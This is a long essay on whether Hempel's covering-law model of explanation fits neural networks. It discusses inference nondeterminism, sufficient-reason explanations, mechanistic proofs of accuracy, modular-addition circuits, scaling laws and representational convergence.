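However, we can also reason from the output to the input. When a = 1 and b = 2, the output is "no". The nearest inputs that give "yes" lie just past a = 1.25 and b = 1.5, where the score crosses 0. Programmers have written tools that do this calculation for large networks, for example to tell a rejected applicant what would have had to be different. So if the output had been "yes", and the input as close as possible to the actual one, a would have been about 1.25. But the output doesn't explain why somebody entered 1, so the asymmetry objection applies here too.

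Buijsman's solution relies on the order of the steps in a program. Any computer that runs the network must have the input before it can calculate the output, and changing the output afterwards does not alter the input. The direction of explanation therefore comes from the causal order of the steps in the machine.

Buijsman accepts that this won't work for every explanation of a network. Some rest on a theorem, such as one by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about tests that estimate a person's risk of carrying a disease. If more women than men are carriers, the test must, except in special cases, have at least one of three faults. Its estimates may be systematically too high or too low for one sex, it may give healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other, or it may give carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other. The theorem explains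 why engineers who remove one of these faults keep finding another, and it involves no sequence of steps. Buijsman thinks the direction of such explanations must come from something else.

If he is right that a network is a mathematical object, the deduction for the two-unit network has a gap. That the function gives "yes" for 1 and 1 is a truth of arithmetic, and no experiment could refute it. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted premises with empirical content. What we set out to explain was an event, the appearance of "yes" on a screen, and to reach it we need one more premise:

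```
L5  Whenever this computer runs the program, it displays the value
    that the function has for the input.
```

L5 is a better candidate for a law in Hempel's sense than anything in the list of weights, because it is general, supports claims about untried inputs, and could turn out to be false. Engineers can give reasons for believing it that are based on the physics of circuits. In Buijsman's version, the machine and the function will agree as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly.

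### When the same weights give different outputs

L5 can fail even on a machine with no bugs or faults. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1.

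The effects are easiest to see in large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible next token a score. At a setting called temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so there is no deliberate randomness. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

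The cause of this matters a great deal for the deduction. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes in the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics chip. If the order depended on which thread finished first, the output would vary by chance from one run to the next. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation. The same calculation on the same chip gives identical results every time, but a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

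Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, provide further evidence for the batch explanation. They ran a small language model over 32,640 prediction steps, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps (0.19 per cent). Nothing changed when they repeated the unbatched run as a control. All 62 changes came at near-ties, where the two best tokens had scores less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3 per cent of the steps were that close. The results were identical for batches of 16, 32 and 64, and the researchers describe the disturbance as "a small set of arithmetic paths" rather than noise.

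Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so even a change in one token in 500 can affect the rest of an answer. In a test on school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8 per cent of a model's answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Yuan and colleagues tried four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. When one model ran in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero on that competition, though small differences remained on other tests.

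Image classifiers vary too, but usually less visibly. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) report in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* that Schlögl and colleagues ran a ResNet-18, the same design as the mammogram classifier, on 75 different computers and got as many as 26 distinct sets of outputs. In their own experiment, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra gave 1,000 pictures to a small classifier, using two different pieces of software to carry out its arithmetic. All 1,000 outputs differed in their last digits, but no predicted label changed. When they converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers, the outputs were identical to the last bit.

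Labels can change when the scores are close. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, show an abdominal CT image that a model labelled correctly in a standard set-up but labelled a chest X-ray when two graphics chips shared the work. They produced such disagreements for between 21 and 43 per cent of images with a ResNet-18 and another image model, but they did so by deliberately making small changes to the images until the two set-ups gave different labels. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen with ordinary scans.

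Wang and colleagues write the output as a function of the weights, the input and what they call the execution stack, meaning the software, number format and division of labour used for the calculation. This is the right repair for covering-law explanations. L5 should be that the computer displays the result of *its own* arithmetic on these weights and this input, and another C line should describe that arithmetic, including the batch size. The deduction is then valid again, but it is longer, and most chatbot users can't construct it because they don't know how many other people are using the server, which affects the batch size.

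We can often do without the extra line. For a = 1 and b = 1, the two-unit network's score is 1.5, so we can deduce "yes" from the much weaker premise that rounding errors add up to less than 1.5. But at a = 0 and b = 1.166, the exact score is only 0.002. That gives "yes", while a machine that rounded b to 1.17 would get −0.01 and display "no". Engineers use the same idea to make language models' answers repeatable. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that rechecks a token only when the top scores are close, which happened at 18.56 per cent of steps with Llama-3.1-8B. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) runs checks only for users who have asked for repeatable answers.

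Most chatbots also run above temperature zero, so the program picks the next token at random, using the network's probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. If the program picks "have", the weights and the input neither imply that token nor make it probable enough for an IS explanation. Páez says that a trained model "does not behave stochastically", which is true of the network but not of the whole chatbot. But the random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called a seed, so someone who knew the seed could add it to the premises and deduce the token.

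### What the deduction leaves out

So the weights, the input and the details of the machine explain why a particular output appeared, and the premises include a law if we count L5 as one. But the explanation is poor in some respects. When a and b are both 1, we used L1 and the value of a, but neither made any difference, because the output is "yes" whenever b is 1 or less. The value of a is as irrelevant here as the spell is in the hexed-salt explanation.

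We can improve on it by first deriving a narrower law, "whenever b is at most 1, the output is 'yes'", and then deducing the output from that. Erasmus and colleagues call this step interpretation, which means replacing an explanation with one that people can understand more easily. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, |x|. If we only care about positive inputs, we can say that the network returns x. In both cases the narrower law follows from the wider one, so no accuracy is lost. Computer scientists also have ways of finding the inputs that suffice for an output in larger networks.

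Many of the methods now in use offer an approximation instead. An engineer might train a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network. Páez points out that such a substitute is strictly false as a description of the original, and so fails Hempel's requirement that an explanation be true. Erasmus and colleagues reply in effect that the tree can be made as accurate as one likes, but they concede that accurate trees tend to be very large and therefore little easier to understand than the network.

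The deduction also takes the weights as premises, so it cannot explain them. Páez observes that the covering-law models in this debate explain particular events, so they apply to one classification at a time and don't explain the network as a whole. Erasmus and colleagues propose an IS explanation of a network's accuracy, with "details about the training process" as its statistical laws. They don't say what those laws are, and Páez finds it unclear how such details could be laws.

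The answers to many practical questions about a network lie in its training. Buijsman gives the example of face-recognition systems that worked much less well on people with dark skin. Engineers traced the problem to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and adding more varied photographs reduced the gap. Someone could have deduced each error from the weights and the photograph without discovering that the training data was the cause.

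## Can a network's behaviour be proved from a description of how it works?

Anyone who deduces an output from all the weights has to include even those that made no difference. Some computer scientists try to improve on this by searching for the few input values that guarantee a particular output. Others work out what algorithm a network has learned and use it to prove how often the network is right.

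### Input values that guarantee an output

Adnan Darwiche, Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and others have studied a kind of explanation that Darwiche calls a sufficient reason. Let f be the network's function, v the actual input, and the domain the set of all inputs that we allow for. Then:

```
A set S of inputs is sufficient if, for every x in the domain,
    x_i = v_i for all i in S   implies   f(x) = f(v).
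```

S is a sufficient reason if S is sufficient and no smaller set
    within S is sufficient.
```

In other words, if we hold the inputs in S at their actual values, the output stays the same whatever the other inputs do.

In the two-unit network, let a and b each range from 0 to 2:

score = max(0, 2a − b) − 3·max(0, b − 1) + 0.5

The input is again a = 1 and b = 1, which gives "yes". To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with both values fixed and try to release them one at a time. It first releases a and looks for a value of a that gives "no" while b stays at 1. None exists, because the score is never below 0.5 when b is 1, so a stays free. The program then releases b as well and finds that a = 1 and b = 2 give a score of −2.5, which means "no", so it fixes b again. The same pair of values shows that fixing only a = 1 is not enough, so b = 1 is the only sufficient reason.

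This gives a very short covering-law explanation:

```
L  Whenever b = 1 and a is between 0 and 2, the output is "yes".
C  On this occasion b = 1 and a is between 0 and 2.
----------------------------------------------------------------
E  On this occasion the output is "yes".
```

L is general and follows from the full list of weights. It's a minimal covering law in Hempel's sense, and it omits the exact value of a, which is irrelevant. But L is narrower than the law we derived earlier, which covers every b up to 1. The procedure can't produce that law because it can fix inputs only at their actual values. L also depends on the ranges we chose for a and b.

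An output may have several sufficient reasons. If a bank's program approves everyone who has either a high income or large savings, an applicant with both has two such reasons, and the search will return whichever it finds first. Both deductions are valid, and the DN model gives no basis for preferring one over the other.

The difficulty is the amount of computation the search requires. Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, so two units give four cases to consider and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Programs can dismiss many cases at once, but *FAME* (2026) still describes the computation required as a major hurdle for large networks. Researchers have two ways to reduce it. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first shrinks the network so that whatever is sufficient in the small version is also sufficient in the original, then restores detail only where necessary. *FAME*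 calculates with ranges instead of exact values. For example, if b = 1 and a is anywhere from 0 to 2, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 3, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 3 and the score between 0.5 and 3.5. That proves the "yes" in one pass. In bigger networks the calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the program may keep an input that it could have released. The result is still a guarantee, though perhaps not a smallest one.

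With this approach, *FAME* reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Exact methods are intractable for that network. Mammograms have far more pixels, and language models are much larger networks. Faster tools don't give the guarantee. When *Explaining, Fast and Slow* checked two popular ones, Anchors and SIS, at most a quarter of the sets they returned were sufficient.

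### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

A sufficient reason explains one output. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove something about a network's behaviour as a whole. Páez thought the covering-law models in this debate could not explain that overall behaviour.

They trained 151 small networks to read a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are about 16.8 million such lists, and on average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them. Each network was a one-layer transformer, a much simplified version of the design behind chatbots. Its main component, attention, gives each number in the list a weight and adds up the numbers' contributions in proportion to those weights.

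The researchers analysed one of the networks in detail, then checked their findings against the rest. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. In the list 5, 40, 12, 41, 41 therefore gets about 77 per cent of the attention, 40 gets about 23 per cent, and the others get practically none. Each number mostly raises its own score as a possible answer, so the network outputs 41. This mechanism is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but very few lists contain only such numbers.

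A proof here guarantees that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every possible list and counting the correct answers always provides such a proof. Gross and colleagues compared this method with 101 other strategies, most of which made more use of how the network works. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that gives the right answer on certain simple lists must also give the right answer on more varied ones. For the list 3, 9, 20, 7, it is enough to check lists that end in 7, have 20 as their largest number, and contain at most one other value, either 3 or 9. Other strategies save more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers as if each were the worst case among them.

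| Strategy | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use the cheapest approximations for two components | 2 million | 28.3% |

The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because they assume the worst about several parts of the network separately. When two parts depend on the same number in the list but are at their worst for different values of it, the two worst cases cannot occur together. A partial correction raised the proved accuracy from 35 per cent to the 70 per cent in the third row. Among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the description more closely.

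The reduction in computation grows with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, running every case would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The strategy in the second row proved 88 per cent accuracy in under two minutes.

These proofs fit the DN schema well:

```
L  For every network of this design, checking program V returns a
   figure no higher than the network's accuracy.
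C  This network has such-and-such weights, for which V returns 0.95.
--------------------------------------------------------------------
E  This network is right on at least 95 per cent of lists.
```

L covers every network of the design, including ones nobody has trained. But L is a theorem, so this deduction, like the one from all the weights, applies to what appears on a screen only if we add a premise about the computer.

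The proof by running the network on every list fits the schema just as well. Its general premise is that the accuracy is the share of right answers over all lists, and its particular facts are the 16.8 million results. Hardly anyone would call that an explanation of why the network is accurate, so something that the DN conditions don't mention must make the shorter proof more explanatory. The shorter proof has no fewer premises, since V still reads all the weights, but the mechanism reduces the number of steps from the weights to the conclusion.

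### How a small network adds

For a general premise about the mechanism itself, the best case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 4 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that had learned to add in this way. According to the summary in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), the clock had 113 hours, and the network worked like this:

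1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point at angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Counting up by 113 brings the point back to where it started, just as on the clock.
2. It combines the two points to get the angle of the sum, using the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
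3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is one too high would score 0.71, close to the right answer's 1. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores about −2.

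Step 2 multiplies coordinates together, but the units that we have met only multiply by fixed weights, add, and cut off negative values. Nanda and colleagues didn't say how such units manage it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related network with a 59-hour clock. This network averages the two points instead of multiplying coordinates. The midpoint lies in the direction w(a+b)/2 (or directly opposite), so the remaining job is to double that angle. Each of 512 units has its own angle φ. Its output depends on how the midpoint's direction compares with φ, and it votes on the answers according to 2φ. The sum of all these votes is close to an integral that we can work out exactly:

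∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score from step 3, up to a constant. The units act like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

Yip and colleagues measured an average error of 3 to 5 per cent between the network's sum and the integral. Without trying every input, they could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on k. They had no efficient way to show how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. Of the 151 such networks they trained, 100 had the expected pattern in every unit.

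Averaging works poorly when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre and has almost no direction. The network compensates with a smaller signal at twice the frequency. As a result, its scores match the formula for multiplying (R² of 0.98) better than the formula for averaging (0.86), and anyone who judged by the outputs would pick the wrong mechanism. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes artificial data in which each formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in scores that the other mechanism produced. Because outputs can mislead in this way, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Even then, whether the two mechanisms count as different depends on the level of detail.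 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a premise of the kind we were looking for. It concerns two-layer networks whose weights are cosines of this sort, with the output angle equal to the sum of the two input angles and the input angles drawn at random. The paper proves that, on any clock with an odd prime number of hours, the probability that such a network adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of units grows. This result is about the mechanism, and it supports claims about networks that nobody has built.

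Applying the theorem to an actual network takes two more steps. The first is to calculate how fast the probability rises, because a limit alone implies nothing about a network with 512 units. The second is to check that the network's weights are close enough to cosines, because trained weights only approximate them. They do so with some regularity. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found single-frequency cosines in every training run, with the output angle double the input angle. But although the theorem is general, whether a particular network fits it is still a fact about that network.

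### Explanations that fail the test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, show why it matters to check such descriptions. They trained networks to take two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and return the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues turned one of these, which sorts the rearrangements into families called cosets, into a checking program, but it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any of their 100 networks. A program based on their own account, which combines ideas from both teams, proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that trying every pair would take.

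The checking program uses the explanation only to decide where to look and doesn't assume it is true, so a bad explanation can make the resulting figure low but not false. Wu and colleagues' program proved nothing for about half of the networks, and they found on inspection that many of these did not follow the mechanism. Experiments had been less able to distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. The team behind the coset account had altered parts of a network and observed the effect on its outputs. Wu and colleagues ran the same experiments on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and got similar results.

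A low figure is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high figure is for it, because whoever wrote the checking program may have assumed the worst case more often than necessary. Wu and colleagues say this about their own treatment of cosets.

### Large networks, and estimates in place of proofs

All of these networks are tiny. In larger ones, errors compound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle prove things about a many-layered network from a simplified description of each layer. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound multiplied by the most that the layer could magnify an error, plus the error added by the layer's own simplified description. If 30 layers could each magnify an error threefold, an initial error of one millionth could in theory grow to 200 million. Actual errors seldom grow like this, but a proof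 has to rule it out. Gross and colleagues ran into the problem even in one layer. When they simplified three of its components separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up.

Another approach is to change the network to make it easier to prove things about. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a short symbolic program for handling quotation marks, and proves that the resulting circuit makes the right choices on 1,280 listed prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. A claim about 1,280 listed prompts is also close to the kind of summary that Hempel refused to call a law, although the proof also covers small disturbances of the network's calculation.

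The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that also funded Gross and colleagues' project, has proposed giving up on certainty. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all point the same way, but typically to about 0.1 if their directions are independent. A proof must allow for a total of 1 unless someone can rule it out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a "heuristic estimator" that would start by assuming independence. If two units in a network were each active on half of all inputs, it would estimate that both are active on a quarter. If someone then pointed out that both respond to the same feature, it would raise the estimate towards a half.

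These estimates resemble IS explanations in that adding a true premise can undermine either. But the uncertainty is unusual, because a given network's accuracy is a fixed mathematical fact that we know only incompletely. The premises also contain no statistical law, unless the presumption of independence counts as one.

So far the estimator is more a specification than a method. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed finding any estimator that met their requirements as an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center and Boston University, still called it hypothetical. It added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that further arguments would probably raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher. The paper also reported obstacles to building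 an accurate estimator for two test problems.

### Parts and activities

Many people will feel they understand modular addition once they have seen the points on the circle, before anyone proves a theorem. The new mechanists think understanding should work this way. Rabiza applies their view to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. To explain a network's behaviour, one identifies the parts, finds out what each does, and shows how they produce the behaviour together. His examples include a study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of units that respond to curves in photographs. Units in early layers respond to simple stripes and feed units that respond to rough lines. Those feed units for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors.

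There is no deduction here, and nobody has labelled any statement a law, but mechanists disagree about whether laws are present anyway. Rabiza quotes Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition, in which the parts of a mechanism interact "according to direct causal laws". Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver instead described mechanisms in terms of entities and their activities. Rabiza holds that mechanisms ultimately rest on physical laws, but that explanations normally stop much earlier, at parts the relevant discipline takes for granted.

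A mechanism tells us the order in which things happen and which parts matter, and a deduction can lack both. But describing a mechanism doesn't give us a way to tell whether a step is missing. Nanda and colleagues' account was convincing for a year or more while one of its steps was still a black box. Experiments supported the coset account, but it could not guarantee that the network would get even one answer right.

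Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They discuss CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. When someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake. Kästner and Crook value this finding because it also helps people predict what the network will do with new pictures. But to predict that the same label on a pear would also fool CLIP, one has to assume that these units respond the same way to untested pictures. That assumption is a lawlike statement about CLIP, even if nobody lists it as a premise.

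## Are there laws that hold across trained networks?

A lawlike statement about CLIP covers one network, as a list of its weights does. Páez counts this narrowness against treating a trained model as a set of laws. Physicists use the same pendulum formula for every pendulum clock. Regularities that hold for many networks, including ones nobody has trained, would be better candidates for laws.

### How loss falls with size and data

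The best-known candidates are scaling laws, which engineers use to decide how large to make a language model and how much text to train it on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, a Google company, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set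 how large these terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives:

```
limited size   406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34     = 0.083
limited data   410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28   = 0.163
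L            = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163         = 1.94
```

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent.

The calculation has the form of a DN explanation, with the formula as the law and Chinchilla's N and D as the particular facts. The formula also supports claims about models that nobody has trained. For example, Chinchilla's loss would have been about 1.91 with twice as much data.

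In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the formula fitted them badly with these constants. The constants also disagreed with the results of the two other methods that Hoffmann's team had used. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues traced these problems to the fitting program, which had stopped too early, and to rounding in the printed constants. Their own fit was E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

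The two sets of constants have these consequences for Chinchilla:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best model for the same computing | 32 billion weights, 3.0 trillion tokens | 73 billion weights, 1.3 trillion tokens |

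The last row relies on the rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to N times D. The totals differ by less than 2 per cent, so either formula would do for predicting the loss. But the part of the loss due to limited data is more than twice as large under the first formula as under the second. Hempel and Oppenheim required true premises, so at most one of these deductions can be an explanation, and we can't tell which from the totals because they are so close. The last row favours the newer fit, because that fit's recommendation nearly matches the model that Hoffmann's team built based on its other methods.

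In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended that engineers with ten times as much computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team instead recommended increasing both by about the same factor. Later researchers traced part of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team had counted weights, since it left out those that turn tokens into numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews these disputes, tests how well the 2022 findings hold up under changes to the analysis, and concludes that the Chinchilla advice is robust.

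The advice could be sound even if the Chinchilla formula is only approximately right. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a rival that combines size and data differently. Both fit one large collection of training runs almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998. On models larger than those used for the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times the rival's, but their errors were nearly equal on the runs furthest from the fitted ones. The title of another paper, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), connects scaling laws with the "Rashomon effect", statisticians' term for when very different models fit the same data about equally well.

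Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the constants hold only within a family of similar architectures. We could get a law that covers many families by leaving the constants open, as we did with g in the pendulum formula. But engineers can find A and α only by fitting losses of the kind the law is supposed to explain, whereas a physicist can measure g without timing any pendulums, by dropping a stone.

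### Is a theory of training on the way?

Simon and his thirteen co-authors think that a scientific theory of neural networks is forming, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". It would describe training much as statistical mechanics describes a gas, by predicting averages and ignoring most of the detail. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which scientists also found before anyone could explain them. They write that "we still do not know" why loss follows this kind of formula or what fixes α and β. Some researchers attribute the exponents to structure in the data, but the architecture and the training method may matter too. Nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

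Another of their examples comes closer to having an explanation. The learning rate, η, determines how far each training step shifts the weights. If we picture the loss as a landscape, its sharpness is how much it curves in its most curved direction. When every step uses all the training data, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there.

A short deduction shows where 2/η comes from. Let x be the distance of one weight from its best value, and suppose that the loss is ½sx², where s is the sharpness. The slope is then sx, so a training step changes x to

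x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If s is greater than 2/η, the factor (1 − ηs) is below −1, and each step overshoots the best value by more than the last. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 21 the factor is −1.1, so the weight lands 10 per cent further away each time, on alternate sides. Real loss landscapes don't have exactly this shape, and mathematicians have shown that the swings in them tend to push the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near the limit. But nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness climbs to the limit in realistic networks.

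This regularity is a good candidate for a law because it holds for different architectures and supports claims about learning rates that nobody has tried. Part of it also follows from the training rule, much as the pendulum formula follows from Newton's mechanics. Engineers already rely on a related result. If they scale a network's settings in a certain way, the best learning rate for a narrow network remains nearly the best for a much wider one, so they can tune the narrow network and then train the wide one.

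Simon and colleagues also discuss reasons for doubt. Researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one, and the systems they can solve exactly are far simpler than language models. Some critics say we need a theory of data instead, because most of what a network learns comes from its data. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently had large networks to experiment on, that partial theories are already useful, and that a theory of data is part of the project. Most importantly, they concede that most large-scale measurements of networks obey no simple law, or don't seem to "until plotted against the right quantity". That qualification makes the optimistic view hard to refute, since a supporter can always say that nobody has found the right quantity yet. The paper also draws its examples from the successes, so we can learn little from them about how often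 a search for laws succeeds.

### Do networks come to represent things alike?

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation of the photograph. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows cast by a more real world. In their view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of one world, so a network that learns enough from either will model that world.

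We can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may have different lengths and orders. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. To measure how similar two photographs are for a network, one multiplies the matching numbers in their lists and adds up the products. The k photographs with the highest totals are a photograph's nearest neighbours, and the score for two networks is

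score = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

The researchers compared a vision network with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. If a picture's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours have two items in common, the pair contributes 0.2 to the similarity score.

Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision networks. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and because a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best one. The generalization that more capable networks have more similar representations has the form of a law, and it implies that future networks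 will be more alike if they are more capable.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, then measuring how high a score chance alone could produce. One widely used measure, which compares the overall pattern of similarities, correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

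In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) thought this comparison mixed up whether networks agree on overall layout with whether they agree on exact distances. The nearest-neighbour score ignores exact distances, whereas the measures of overall layout depend on them. They therefore joined all the points in each representation with the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links two networks shared. This measure covers the whole layout but ignores distances, and it too rose with ability after the correction. Agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match.

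*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more damaging result. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so the nearest neighbour of a car might be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision network may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When the researchers raised the number of pictures to 15 million, the ten-neighbour score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they compared two vision networks or two language models in the same way, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

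The score for vision and language did hold steady when k, the number of neighbours, was always 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so on this reading the "local" agreement they found was coarse as well.

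They also checked whether the 2024 trend continued in newer language models. It partly held on tests of text prediction and common sense, but not on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. On those, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average agreement would have. A lawlike statement is supposed to support claims about untried cases, and researchers could check some of those cases two years later. The claim that networks trained on overlapping parts of the world come to share broad categories has survived better than the original hypothesis, but it is vaguer.

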